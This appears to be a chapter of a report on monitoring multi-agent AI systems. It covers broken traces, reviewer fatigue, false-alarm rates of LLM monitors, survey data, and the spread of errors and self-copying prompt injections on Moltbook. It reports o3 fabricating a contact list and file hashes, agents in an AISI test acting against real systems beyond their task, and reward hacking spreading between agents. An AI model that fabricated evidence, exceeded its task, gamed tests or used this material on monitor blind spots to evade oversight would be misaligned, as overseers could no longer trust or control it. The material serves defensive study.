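The trace is most likely to split where the order leaves the clinic's systems and enters the supplier's, and both companies would have good reasons to let that happen. OpenTelemetry recommends caution about sending trace identifiers to outside services, because they might reveal how a company's internal systems are organised. It also recommends caution about accepting identifiers from outside, since they might be forged to corrupt the receiver's tracing data or exploit a flaw in the software that reads them.

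Splunk's *Application instrumentation recommendations* is stricter about incoming identifiers. It tells operators not to accept them from clients outside the service's trust boundary and suggests that a firewall could remove them.

A clinic that follows this advice strips the identifiers from its order, and a supplier that follows it ignores any identifiers it receives. Sensible security therefore causes the break, and neither company can repair it by keeping better logs. Continuing a trace across the boundary requires some trust between the parties. For example, the personal agent OpenClaw can continue a trace that began elsewhere if the client sending the identifiers has authenticated itself, according to OpenClaw's *Privacy and trace context*.

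As a fallback, a person could use the marketplace's order number, which both companies know, to put the two traces of the glove order side by side. That would match the orders but not the individual steps, and both companies would still have to open their records. An exchange in a support chat may not have a shared number.

### Contact through a shared file

A file change made long before the order may also have influenced the delivery. Suppose that a month earlier, the supplier's catalogue agent tidied a shared stock file and grouped all medium examination gloves as equivalents. When the delivery subagent found no nitrile gloves in stock, it opened the file and took the next product in the group.

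The catalogue agent never sent the subagent a message, so there was no request to carry the identifiers. One trace records a write to the file, and another records a read a month later. Neither trace refers to the other, although a person who suspects a connection can look for it.

Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem with queues, in which one program leaves a job for another to collect later. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Context Propagation* lists passing work through a queue among the usual causes of broken traces. A developer can fix that by attaching the identifiers to the queued job. With a shared file, somebody would have to store each entry's origin alongside the entry, and the next agent to edit the file would have to preserve that origin.

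Reid and colleagues similarly suggest that if the AI Village's shared file had carried a tag showing who created it and on what evidence, other agents could have distinguished Sonnet's empty file from a real contact list. A file's version history can supply part of this information, since it usually shows which account made each change, but it won't show the agent's reason.

### Retention limits and confidentiality

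When a clinic's agent orders gloves through a supplier's catalogue agent, the catalogue agent's trace may no longer exist by the time the gloves arrive. OpenTelemetry standardises the form of a record but not how long to keep it, which Wang notes is up to each operator. If the clinic keeps its traces for a year and the supplier keeps its traces for 30 days, the complete record of the order lasts only 30 days. If the clinic opens the boxes after six weeks, it can establish what it ordered but not why the supplier sent something else.

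Companies also remove text on purpose. Wang describes a setting in TrueFoundry's gateway that leaves requests and responses out of exported traces but keeps timings, model names and the amount of text processed. This protects customers' information and still lets engineers find a slow or expensive step, but they could not learn from such a trace why the subagent chose latex.

A company that has the full text may also refuse to share it. The supplier's traces could reveal its profit margins or other customers' orders, and the clinic's contain a dentist's medical information.

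The medical information also makes it harder to assign fault. Reid and colleagues recommend giving agents only the information they may pass on, but acknowledge that agents need shared context to make consistent decisions. If the clinic had instructed its agent not to disclose staff health details, the agent may have omitted the allergy to comply with that rule. It could have written "no latex" without giving a reason, but the rule didn't require it to.

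### Three ways that attribution fails

Even if the clinic and the supplier give an investigator everything they have, she may be unable to name the agent at fault. Reid and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons: missing records, complete records in which the decisive step is hard to find, and harm that has no decisive step.

Missing records are the simplest case. If nobody stored the sales agent's instruction, the investigator can't tell whether the sales agent approved any medium glove or the subagent decided that for itself. With better logging, the investigator could have found out.

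Even if she has every message, she still has to work out which step led to the wrong gloves. She could correct one step, such as the sales agent's instruction, then rerun the steps after it and see whether the subagent orders the right gloves. But agents can behave differently even from an identical starting point, so she would need many runs to learn much. She would also need both companies' agents, and the warehouse's stock data, as they were on the day. The agents' written reasoning may help, but a model can write down one plan and act on another.

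Reid and colleagues treat both failures as record-keeping problems, which seems too optimistic when the records are already complete. The investigator then has the whole sequence but no dependable way to test which part of it caused the mistake.

In the last case, no single step was decisive. The clinic's agent followed a privacy rule and accepted equivalents to avoid a delay. The sales agent relied on the catalogue's grouping, which suits most customers. The subagent chose the closest product that could arrive on time. A different choice by any of them might have prevented the problem, but each choice was reasonable given what the agent knew. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and conclude that an investigator can attribute the outcome only to the agents as a group. Campedelli (2025) argues more broadly in *A Criminology of Machines* that interaction between agents can produce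 behaviour that nobody programmed and that is difficult to explain.

An investigator should rule out missing records before she concludes that an outcome had a diffuse cause, with no single decisive step. When records are missing, such an outcome looks the same as one whose decisive step nobody logged. Every company involved also has an interest in the explanation that blames no one in particular.

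The clinic and the supplier can settle the bill without knowing why the agents chose latex, because their contract can specify who pays for a wrong delivery, whatever the cause. But if nobody finds the cause, the next order may go wrong in the same way.

### What complete records of one's own agents leave out

Even a company with perfect records of its own agents can miss a problem that involves many companies. For example, agents at 300 clinics could order nitrile gloves in the same month and agree to accept equivalents, and several suppliers' agents could respond by sending latex. Each clinic would have a full trace of one wrong delivery, which it returns. Each supplier would have a few dozen complaints and might blame a nitrile shortage. No clinic or supplier could see from its own logs that agents at competing suppliers were all interpreting "equivalent" in the same loose way.

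Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap. A supplier could inspect every step its agents took and find each one acceptable, because the evidence of a shared fault is in its competitors' records. Suppliers may share a fault because their agents run on the same model. The clinics cannot check this unless the marketplace requires suppliers to disclose which models they use.

The marketplace could notice a sudden rise in returned gloves, but only among its own orders, and it can't see the agents' reasoning. A model provider could search for similar decisions across the customers whose text it keeps, but it doesn't know what arrived at the clinics. On the open web, no marketplace sits between the agents, so no operator has an overall view by default.

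Public databases of AI incidents don't fill this gap either. Reid and colleagues explain that these databases record harms only once they become public, which favours dramatic failures over the subtle ones that companies discover internally. A clinic that exchanges a few boxes of gloves, for example, has little reason to report it.

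## How much of the record anyone reviews

A company that records every interaction still needs somebody to read the record. Suppose it runs 200 agents and each sends 500 messages a day, for a total of 100,000 messages. If a person takes two minutes to read a message and decide whether anything is wrong, reviewing one day's messages takes 200,000 minutes, or about 417 eight-hour days. The company would need more than two full-time readers for every agent, which could cancel out any labor the agents save.

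These numbers are invented, and a real reader could skim many routine messages, such as stock checks. Other messages would take longer than two minutes because they mean little out of context. In the glove order, someone who saw only "equivalent accepted" would have to find the original order to know whether there was a problem.

One full-time reader reads 240 messages a day. If ten of the day's 100,000 messages are harmful, a random sample of 240 has about a 2.4 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The reader would find a harmful message roughly once every two months, and by then the agents would have sent more than 400 harmful messages.

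Sampling works much better for common faults. If one message in a hundred contains a particular mistake, the same reader has about a 91 per cent chance of seeing one on the first day. A company can also improve its odds by sampling more heavily from messages about payments or to strangers, but it then has to guess correctly where the harm will be.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 53 per cent of organisations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and have people review only higher-risk actions. The Alliance is a non-profit that publishes research and guidance on computer security.

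This arrangement reduces the reading but doesn't remove it. If one message in a hundred needs approval, the company's 200 agents produce 1,000 requests a day. At two minutes per request, that is still work for four people. One person could clear the same queue in about four hours by spending 15 seconds on each request, which is enough time to read it but rarely enough to check it. The Cloud Security Alliance has itself described human review as a bottleneck and a short-term safeguard.

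Reid and colleagues describe approval fatigue as a slide into reflexive approval, which is easy to understand from the reviewer's side. If 998 of the 1,000 requests are fine, someone who approves them all is right 99.8 per cent of the time. Each refusal delays a colleague's work, while a wrong approval may not come to light for weeks, and until then the reviewer's record looks the same as a careful reviewer's.

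Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking because the machine is usually right. It can affect even a well-rested reviewer who sees only one request a day. Suppose the supplier's delivery subagent had needed a person's approval to change the gloves, and had asked to "substitute equivalent medium examination gloves, on-time delivery". The request sounds sensible, but the subagent that chose the gloves also wrote the request, so anything it overlooked is missing there too. The reviewer would have to open the original order to find the word "nitrile".

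Sending fewer requests helps with reviewer fatigue but does little about automation bias. The company could reduce that bias by showing reviewers the original order beside the agent's summary. It can measure the effect of either change by planting known bad requests in the queue, as Reid and colleagues suggest. If it plants 20 and the reviewer approves 15, the reviewer is probably catching only about a quarter of the bad requests.

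Approval also depends on someone marking the right actions as risky. In the version of the glove order where every agent made a reasonable choice, perhaps no one would have thought to send any step for approval.

### What an automated monitor would flag

Companies can have software do much of the reading. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, report that it is now common to use a language model as the monitor. The monitor reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, with the aim of blocking harmful actions before they take effect.

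A monitor can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that the company's monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. With ten harmful messages among 100,000, the day's results would look like this on average:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 98,990 | about 98,991 |
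| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Only about one alarm in 112 is genuine. This happens because harmless messages are so common that 1 per cent of them far outnumber all the harmful ones. If p is the share of messages that are harmful, r the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are genuine = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

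Here p is 0.0001, r is 0.9 and f is 0.01, which gives about 0.009. If 1,000 of the messages were harmful instead of ten, the same monitor would raise about 900 genuine alarms and 990 false ones, so nearly half would be genuine. With only ten harmful messages, the company would have to cut the false-flag rate from one in 100 to about one in 11,000 for half the alarms to be genuine.

The monitor is still very useful. It reduces the number of reviewers needed from 417 to a little over four, if each alarm takes two minutes. But each reviewer would see about 240 alarms a day, of which about two would be genuine, and this is close to the conditions that cause approval fatigue. An alarm often takes longer than two minutes to judge, because the reviewer has to work out what the agents were doing. At ten minutes each, the company would need 21 reviewers.

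A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harm. When AISI built a monitor to find models cheating in its tests, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It also checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how much it missed. AISI treats the resulting count as a lower bound on the amount of cheating.

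The company also has to decide whether an alarm should block a message or only notify a person. Blocking on every alarm would lose its agents about 1,000 legitimate messages a day, some of them partway through a purchase. If an alarm only notifies a person, the exchange continues while the alarm waits for review. The boots refund took forty seconds, so a reviewer who opened the alarm after five minutes would have found the refund already complete.

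### Reviewers that share a model with the agents

A second monitor can reduce false alarms by checking whatever the first one flags. If the second is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about eight of the nine genuine alarms remain and the 1,000 false ones fall to about ten, leaving about 18 alarms that one person could review in a morning.

But that calculation depends on the monitors making mistakes independently. A second monitor that runs on the same model with similar instructions is likely to misjudge many of the same messages. In the extreme case, the company would pay for two monitors that raise the same 1,009 alarms. The mistakes of real monitors presumably overlap in part.

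A monitor can also share errors with the agent it reviews. If a model tends to read "equivalent" as covering any medium examination glove, an agent running on it may choose latex, and a monitor running on the same model may read the trace and find nothing wrong. The monitor's 90 per cent catch rate would be an average over all kinds of harm, and its rate for its own model's mistakes could be much lower. Shared errors also matter outside review, because they can spread from one agent to another.

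Using a different company's model for the monitor should help, but there are few to choose from. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that nearly all of the 30 agent products they studied relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. They note that this helps evaluators, who can focus on understanding a handful of models. Customers also can't always choose the model. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build sales and marketing agents, supported only OpenAI's models and selected among them automatically.

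Ordinary code can also act as a reviewer. In the glove order, a few lines could have compared the material in the order with the material in the warehouse reservation and stopped the shipment. Such a check has none of a language model's reading habits, but someone has to think of it beforehand.

### Monitors that read one trace at a time

Even a monitor that never misjudged a trace would miss some harm if it read each agent's trace separately. Suppose forty of the company's agents each email one customer's address to the same outside recipient. In each trace, the monitor sees an agent answering a plausible question from a delivery firm. Someone who sorted the whole company's messages by recipient would see that one outsider was collecting customers' addresses.

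Abilities that are dangerous only in combination cause the same problem. In the payroll example, the agent that reads the records and the agent that sends the mail could each follow its own rules, so neither trace would contain an obvious violation.

The two parts of a problem can also occur at different times. A monitor reading one trace from the AI Village would have seen an agent following up a lead. To learn that the lead was false, the monitor would have had to track Sonnet's empty file back to its creation.

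The company could feed several traces to the monitor together, but it would have to choose which ones. Two hundred agents form 19,900 possible pairs, and some harms involve more than two agents. It makes more sense to group traces by something they share, such as a recipient, a file or a customer account. Grouping by recipient would reveal the stranger collecting addresses, but not two agents that each leak half of a secret to a different recipient.

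A monitor also has no access to an outside counterparty's reasoning. The insurer's monitor could detect that a policyholder's agent reworded its answer five times, but not whether the agent was correcting a misunderstanding or trying phrases until one worked.

### What the AI Agent Index found

Staufer and colleagues examined in detail what agent products offered for monitoring at the end of 2025. They selected 30 products from 95 candidates. To qualify, a product had to work with limited oversight, plan towards broad goals, use tools to change things and cope with vague instructions. It also had to be publicly available and either popular or made by a prominent or highly valued company. Twelve were chat applications, five were browser agents and 13 were enterprise platforms for automating work.

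For each product, the researchers filled in 45 fields, and a second person checked every entry. They used public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the developers, but did not test how the agents behaved. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of them gave substantive comments. The study therefore measures what companies disclose, and a product with excellent but undocumented monitoring could look the same as one with none.

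Ten of the 30 products gave users a detailed trace of the agent's actions and reasoning. Another six showed a summary of the reasoning without a detailed record of tool use. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only told users when they reached a usage limit. For many enterprise platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

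On six of the products, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and OpenAI's AgentKit, agents that started automatically could finish a task with nobody present. HubSpot's Breeze required approval by default when a business set up an agent, but agents that started automatically could work without approval.

Products also varied in how easily users could intervene. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four had none, although their agents ran autonomously, and some enterprise platforms let a customer stop all of its agents at once but not individual ones. Users of Perplexity's browser Comet could not easily redirect the agent until it had finished, so watching it closely would have been of limited use.

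Staufer and colleagues found that disclosure was missing for 21 of the 30 products, which makes review harder for the other side of an interaction. Six products used browser identifiers that made their traffic resemble an ordinary person's. A shop that wanted to review its conversations with customers' agents would first have to work out which conversations those were. Enterprise platforms generally left disclosure to the business that deployed the agent.

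Eight of the 45 fields covered safety matters such as testing, guardrails and known incidents. Across the 30 products, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields. Twenty-five products had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Nine had published capability test results, often without comparable information about safety.

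Only six products supported A2A, and all six were enterprise platforms. Enterprise platforms also had the largest share of safety entries missing, at 66 per cent. Buyers therefore had the least safety information about the kind of product most likely to connect to other companies' agents. Agents have become much more common since the end of 2025, and some of these products have probably improved.

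### What companies say about their own monitoring

Surveys are more recent, but nearly all come from companies that sell monitoring or security products. Token Security, which sells tools for managing the accounts that software uses, commissioned a Cloud Security Alliance survey published in April 2026. In it, 68 per cent of organisations said they were highly confident in their visibility into their agents. Yet 82 per cent had discovered at least one agent or workflow in the past year that their security or IT staff did not know about, and 65 per cent had had at least one agent-related incident.

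The first two groups add up to 150% (68% plus 82%), so at least half of the organisations were confident in their visibility and had also found an unknown agent. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a company that has just searched for hidden agents and found some may have good reason to feel better informed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* suggests instead that many organisations may see enough for daily operations but not enough for governance.

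Fifty-nine per cent of the organisations described their monitoring as largely periodic. A weekly check could find a pattern of bad refunds but would come too late to stop any particular refund. Even periodic checks may miss old agents, as only 21 per cent of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents and only 19 per cent were highly confident that they retired them fully.

Salt Security, which sells protection for AI agents and the interfaces between programs, asked technology and security professionals how long it would take to "determine every action a specific AI agent took yesterday". In its *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), 15.7 per cent said they could do it in minutes, and 64.5 per cent said they would need hours or days of manual work. The survey, the company's second of the year, drew more than 380 responses, according to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can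 stop AI agents, survey says* (2026), which cautions that they don't represent all organisations that use agents.

That question is useful because it is about a task with a definite end, and people find it harder to exaggerate whether they can finish such a task than how confident they are. It also covers only one agent and one day. 12.5 per cent of respondents could consistently follow all their agents from instruction through tools to outcome, and 17.5 per cent could automatically stop an agent that began to behave unexpectedly in production. For most of the rest, a person would have to act on a monitor's alarm.

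Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, reports that 47 per cent of agents at large firms are "not actively monitored and not secured". Its sample was 750 chief technology officers and technology vice presidents. According to the method note in Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), the polling company Opinion Matters surveyed 500 people in the United States and 250 in Britain in December 2025, all at firms with at least 250 staff.

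Gravitee's phrase combines monitoring and securing, so it is unclear how to count an agent that somebody monitors but has not secured. Respondents also had to estimate a share of all their agents, including any they didn't know they had. Gravitee's best-known figure, 1.5 million agents "at risk of going rogue", is weaker still. It rests on an estimated total of three million agents, which is the average number respondents reported multiplied by the number of large firms in the two countries. Lack of monitoring is also not evidence that an agent is about to misbehave.

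*40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its headline figure from research by the security company Palo Alto Networks. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and that 49 per cent can audit every agent action. These two surveys make the situation look much better than Salt's 12.5 per cent does. The wording probably explains part of the difference, since a company may log every action, and so be able to audit it, without being able to connect those actions into one path.

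The incident figures vary just as much. In Gravitee's survey, 88 per cent of firms had experienced or suspected a security or privacy incident involving an agent in the past year, against 65 per cent with an incident in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey. Salt found that 49.8 per cent had confirmed or suspected that an agent did something unintended, unexpected or unauthorised. One would expect unintended actions to be more common than security incidents, so the companies evidently surveyed different kinds of people or defined their terms differently. The only consistent finding is that incomplete monitoring is common, and the exact percentages deserve little weight.

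None of these percentages measures traffic between agents, either. They cover agents in general, so an agent that only searches its owner's database counts as much as one that negotiates with strangers. The nearest figure comes from an earlier Salt Security survey of 327 security professionals, conducted in early 2026. *The Era of Agentic Security Is Here* (2026) reports that 48.9 per cent of organisations were "essentially blind to non-human traffic". Non-human traffic includes any call from one program to another, and most such programs are not agents.

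Organisations probably review interactions between agents less often than these surveys suggest. An organisation that cannot trace its own agent's work from instruction to outcome probably cannot trace a task that passes to a second agent, especially one that belongs to somebody else.

### What the leading laboratories publish

The companies that build the models might be expected to monitor agents more closely than their customers do. Staufer and colleagues found the most thorough safety reporting at large AI companies, and Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with public information in all eight safety fields. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards, which describe a model's risks and its safety test results. Four products had cards for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

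System cards, however, mainly describe how an agent behaved in the developer's tests, and a customer can't learn from those results who will read the agent's traces once she starts using it.

The laboratories' published safeguards for ordinary users rely heavily on the users themselves. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout, and it has a "watch mode" for supervising critical actions live. Three command-line agents asked for confirmation before they edited files or ran commands. These measures give users a chance to intervene, but those users are busy and handed over the task to save time.

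Business customers take on more of the oversight of agents they build themselves. OpenAI supplied optional guardrails for agents built with its AgentKit, but said little about built-in protections. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on such a platform as a joint product that neither party fully sees, because the platform's owner can't anticipate every way customers will use the agent and the customer can't inspect the underlying model.

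It is harder to learn how laboratories monitor the agents they use themselves. The Index covers only public products, and Staufer and colleagues say that systems inside the leading AI companies are much more opaque. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that one frontier AI agent typically reviews another's actions and reasoning, alongside ordinary security monitoring. It does not say how much of each laboratory's traffic this method covers. OpenAI made changes after its own agents used a message board in July 2026.

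Even organisations that specialise in AI risk have had to add live monitoring after something went wrong. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had used their internet access to act against real people and systems, well outside their task. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among the three changes AISI committed to before resuming them. AISI is an evaluator and not a laboratory, but it knew more about the problem than nearly any company that runs agents.

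AISI also reported in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

An outsider judging a laboratory's monitoring would want to know what share of agents' traffic its monitors read, how much known harm they catch, how many false alarms they raise and how soon a person responds. The laboratory could measure the share read and the response time from its own logs. Detection and false alarm rates are harder to measure, because the laboratory can test its monitors only on harm that somebody has already identified or invented. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their effectiveness.

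## Errors, instructions and habits that spread between agents

One agent's output often becomes another agent's input, and the second agent may repeat the first one's mistake to a third. This makes reviewing traces one at a time a bigger problem. How far a mistake travels depends on a few simple quantities that are hard to measure in live systems.

### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists describe an infection by the number of people each infected person goes on to infect, which they call R. The same arithmetic works for a wrong price, a planted instruction or a bad habit. Suppose an agent with a wrong price deals with 10 other agents. The chance that it passes the price on to any one of them is 0.4, and the chance that an agent receiving the price accepts it is 0.2. Then:

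R = contacts × chance of acceptance × chance of passing on = 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8

Each agent with the wrong price passes it to 0.8 others on average, those pass it to 0.64 more, and so on. The average outbreak therefore reaches 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first. In about 43 per cent of cases the first agent passes the price to no one, so some outbreaks must be much larger than five.

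With 15 contacts, R is 1.2, so each round of spread is larger on average than the last, and the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of new agents. About two in three such outbreaks still die out by chance while they are small. R reaches 1 at 12.5 contacts, and a company could cross that threshold by connecting its agents to one more shared channel, without changing any agent.

Imperfect safeguards can stop the growth. If a check halves the chance of acceptance in the second case, R falls to 0.6 and the average outbreak shrinks to 2.5 agents.

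The model assumes that all agents are alike, that every contact is with an agent that has not yet received the item, and that the item doesn't change as it spreads. None of these assumptions holds for real agents. Some language models refuse items that others accept. Agents in one team mostly deal with each other, so their contacts overlap. A shared file can also reach every agent at once.

The model also assumes that each exposure has the same independent chance of changing an agent's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this by showing coding agents different numbers of teammates who had cheated. With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, 17 per cent of agents cheated after seeing no cheats and 58 per cent after seeing one. If each further cheat had had the same independent effect, about 89 per cent would have cheated after seeing three, but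 only 68 per cent did. The first example apparently influenced most of the agents that could be influenced, so an estimate of R from early spread may be too high for later spread.

### Mistakes that later agents build on

The insurer with three agents shows the simplest kind of spread. Suppose the reading agent misreads a claim for a $480 bicycle as $4,800. The assessing agent finds that $4,800 is below the policy's limit and approves the claim. The third agent then pays it, so the insurer loses money even though only the first agent made a mistake.

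Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure. If each of three agents introduces an error into 2 per cent of claims and nobody corrects any, about 6 per cent of claims contain an error by the end. With 20 such agents, the share is about 33 per cent.

Someone watching only the payment agent would see it pay an approved claim correctly. To find the mistake, they would have to compare the reading agent's output with the original receipt.

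A structured handoff, in which agents fill in a form instead of writing prose, catches only some errors. It would have caught the missing departure airport in the flight booking, but not the $4,800 entered instead of $480, because the form would accept either amount. The form would help more if it included the receipt, so that the assessing agent could check the amount against it.

### When agreement is weak evidence

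The insurer might use three assessing agents to catch errors and follow the majority. If each is wrong on 10 per cent of claims and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8 per cent. If all three always make the same mistakes, as agents that share a model might, the majority is still wrong on 10 per cent. The insurer may then be worse off than with one agent, because people are less likely to check a unanimous decision.

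Reid and colleagues distinguish two causes of this false consensus. In conformity bias, agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. In monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, even if they never communicate. The insurer can reduce conformity bias by making each agent commit to an answer before it sees the others' answers. This doesn't prevent monoculture collapse, and the obvious remedy for that is to use different models.

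Models from different suppliers can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a question with three wrong options, two models that both guessed wrong at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so buying the best model from each supplier is unlikely to eliminate shared errors.

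These results come from tests rather than from observing agents at work. The 60 per cent figure doesn't measure how often two models get the same question wrong, but it does show that when they do, the second will often confirm the first one's mistake. Someone watching one assessing agent would see it agree with two others and would probably be reassured.

### The contact list that never existed

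In the AI Village, a live deployment, a made-up 93-person contact list spread between agents. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented the list and a "personal alumni slack" while the agents were organising a public event in San Francisco. Sonnet's empty file was named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

AI Digest's timeline records that while the agents searched Google Drive, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that were not there. A SHA-256 hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so quoting one normally implies that the file exists. The agents received a message stating "categorically" that no sign-ups had been lost and suggesting that one agent had hallucinated the responses and the others had recorded them.

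The agents' memories help explain why such a claim can persist after it has been corrected. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how agents in the Village can check a claim against their action logs within a session. Between sessions they rely on summaries, and after enough summaries only the conclusion is left. A first note might record that o3 mentioned a list nobody had opened, while a later one says only that the list is missing. The next agent takes the second note as fact, and even after a correction in the chat, it reads the claim again every time it reloads its memory.

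An observer watching only Sonnet would have seen it create an empty file on request, which is a small and forgettable error.

Using models from different companies did not prevent any of this, as o3 came from OpenAI and Sonnet from Anthropic. The source labels that Reid and colleagues suggest for shared files would have helped more, but agents that write their own labels could invent evidence in them, as o3 invented hashes. Software would have to generate the labels from the files themselves, which in this case would have shown a size of zero.

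### Instructions that ask agents to copy them

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a line telling any agent that reads it to approve payment. The line normally affects only the agents that read the invoice, because nothing makes them repeat it to other agents.

A self-copying injection also contains a request that the agent copy the injected text into its own messages or files. Lee and Tiwari (2024) called this attack "Prompt Infection" and compared it to a computer virus. In terms of the model, this request raises the chance that an agent passes the injection on, which is close to zero for an ordinary injection.

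Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, measured how well such texts can spread between agents. Some of the texts promoted an ideology, and others asked for an action, such as running an unknown script. The researchers had a language model rewrite the texts over many generations and kept those that spread best. They then set up a chain of conversations, each between two agents. The agents lost all memory of a conversation once it ended, so a text survived only if an agent saved it to a file.

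How often the text spread depended heavily on which file an agent saved it in. When agents saved it in the file that holds their standing instructions, which the software loads at the start of every session, the other agent became infected in 55 per cent of their later meetings. For agents that saved it anywhere else, the figure was 17 per cent, mainly because they never brought it up. An outbreak would grow at the higher rate if each agent met two others, but at the lower rate each would have to meet six. A company that stops its agents from editing their own standing instructions should therefore remove much of the danger.

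Warnings worked even better. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added one paragraph telling agents to beware of self-spreading ideas, the action texts stopped spreading. They then tried to breed texts that could overcome the warning, using Claude Haiku 4.5, but after more than 150 attempts none had spread beyond one agent. Sometimes the warned agent persuaded the infected one to delete the text. Giving agents a job also helped, largely because they focused on it and failed to pass the text on.

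Mixing models gives uneven protection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not spread the action texts at all, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But in a separate test with a team of coding agents, GPT-5.4 resisted a text promoting AI supremacy that spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash. A model's resistance to one kind of text is a poor predictor of its resistance to another. All of these models now have successors.

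Some texts also changed as they spread. Over several meetings, one that began by promoting American dominance became a note about depending on Linux infrastructure. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that texts could lose their original message and still spread just as well. A filter that searches for the original wording would miss these texts, but one that looks for requests to copy might catch them.

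An observer of a single agent has a fairly good chance of spotting these texts, because they contain explicit instructions to pass them on. Some influences are harder to spot. *Thought Virus* describes experiments in which researchers biased one agent towards a concept using words with no apparent connection to it. The bias weakened as it moved through a network of six agents but did not disappear, and someone reading the messages would have seen nothing obviously wrong.

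### Attempts on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Riegler and Gautam's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Simula, 2026) covers 19,802 posts from the platform's first 72 hours and identifies 506 prompt injection attempts, or 2.6 per cent of posts. It found that one account had written 60 of these, nearly all identical, asking agents to upvote a post and follow an account.

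The report's summary concludes that such manipulation is "both effective and scalable". Its figures support only the claim that it is scalable, because Riegler and Gautam counted attempts and not the agents that obeyed. The summary also attributes 61 per cent of "API injection attempts" to one account, but this refers to 17 of 28 comments, not to most of the 506.

In a larger count with similar results, 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) classified 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days and put 18.28 per cent in a harmful category. Most of those were "manipulative", a label that 10a Labs admits may be too broad. The firmer figure is the 1.48 per cent that were explicitly malicious, such as attempts to steal passwords or get agents to run untrusted commands. Harmful posts often appeared in ordinary discussions about how agents work, so an agent looking for technical help could easily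 come across one.

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for evidence that any of this spread by itself. Among posts up to 18 March 2026, they found about 2,000, from about 400 accounts, that seemed designed to make readers pass something on. One campaign asked agents to post in a particular forum and to append the whole invitation to their future posts, and some did. But seven accounts, posting at matching rates, wrote the great majority of the messages, and the forum soon went quiet when those seven stopped.

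In the model's terms, the invitation reached a first round of agents, but R was too low to sustain a second. A campaign for an invented religion, Crustafarianism, lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down, though people were also sharing it on the ordinary internet. The researchers' own texts also failed on a local imitation of Moltbook, where unrelated posts diluted the message and agents were more suspicious.

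Moltbook could spread instructions much faster, without any persuasion between agents. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that once an agent joins the site, its routine includes fetching a file of instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carrying them out. When Moltbook redesigned that file in March, the number of daily posts halved. Anyone who gained control of the server could presumably have reached most active agents within half an hour, and an observer of one agent would have seen it follow its usual routine.

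### How much of Moltbook was autonomous

It is unclear how many of Moltbook's posts agents wrote without a person prompting them. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out from the timing of posts. Moltbook's agents wake on a schedule, so Li reasoned that an agent left to itself should post at regular intervals, and that a person stepping in would make them less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, counting a result below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent counted as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

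The method can give a high score to an agent even when no person has intervened. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a routine in which an agent wakes, reads the feed and only sometimes posts. If an agent wakes at regular intervals and has a one-in-ten chance of posting each time, its score is √(1 − 0.1), or about 0.95. If it posts more on some days than others, depending on what it reads, the score can exceed 1.

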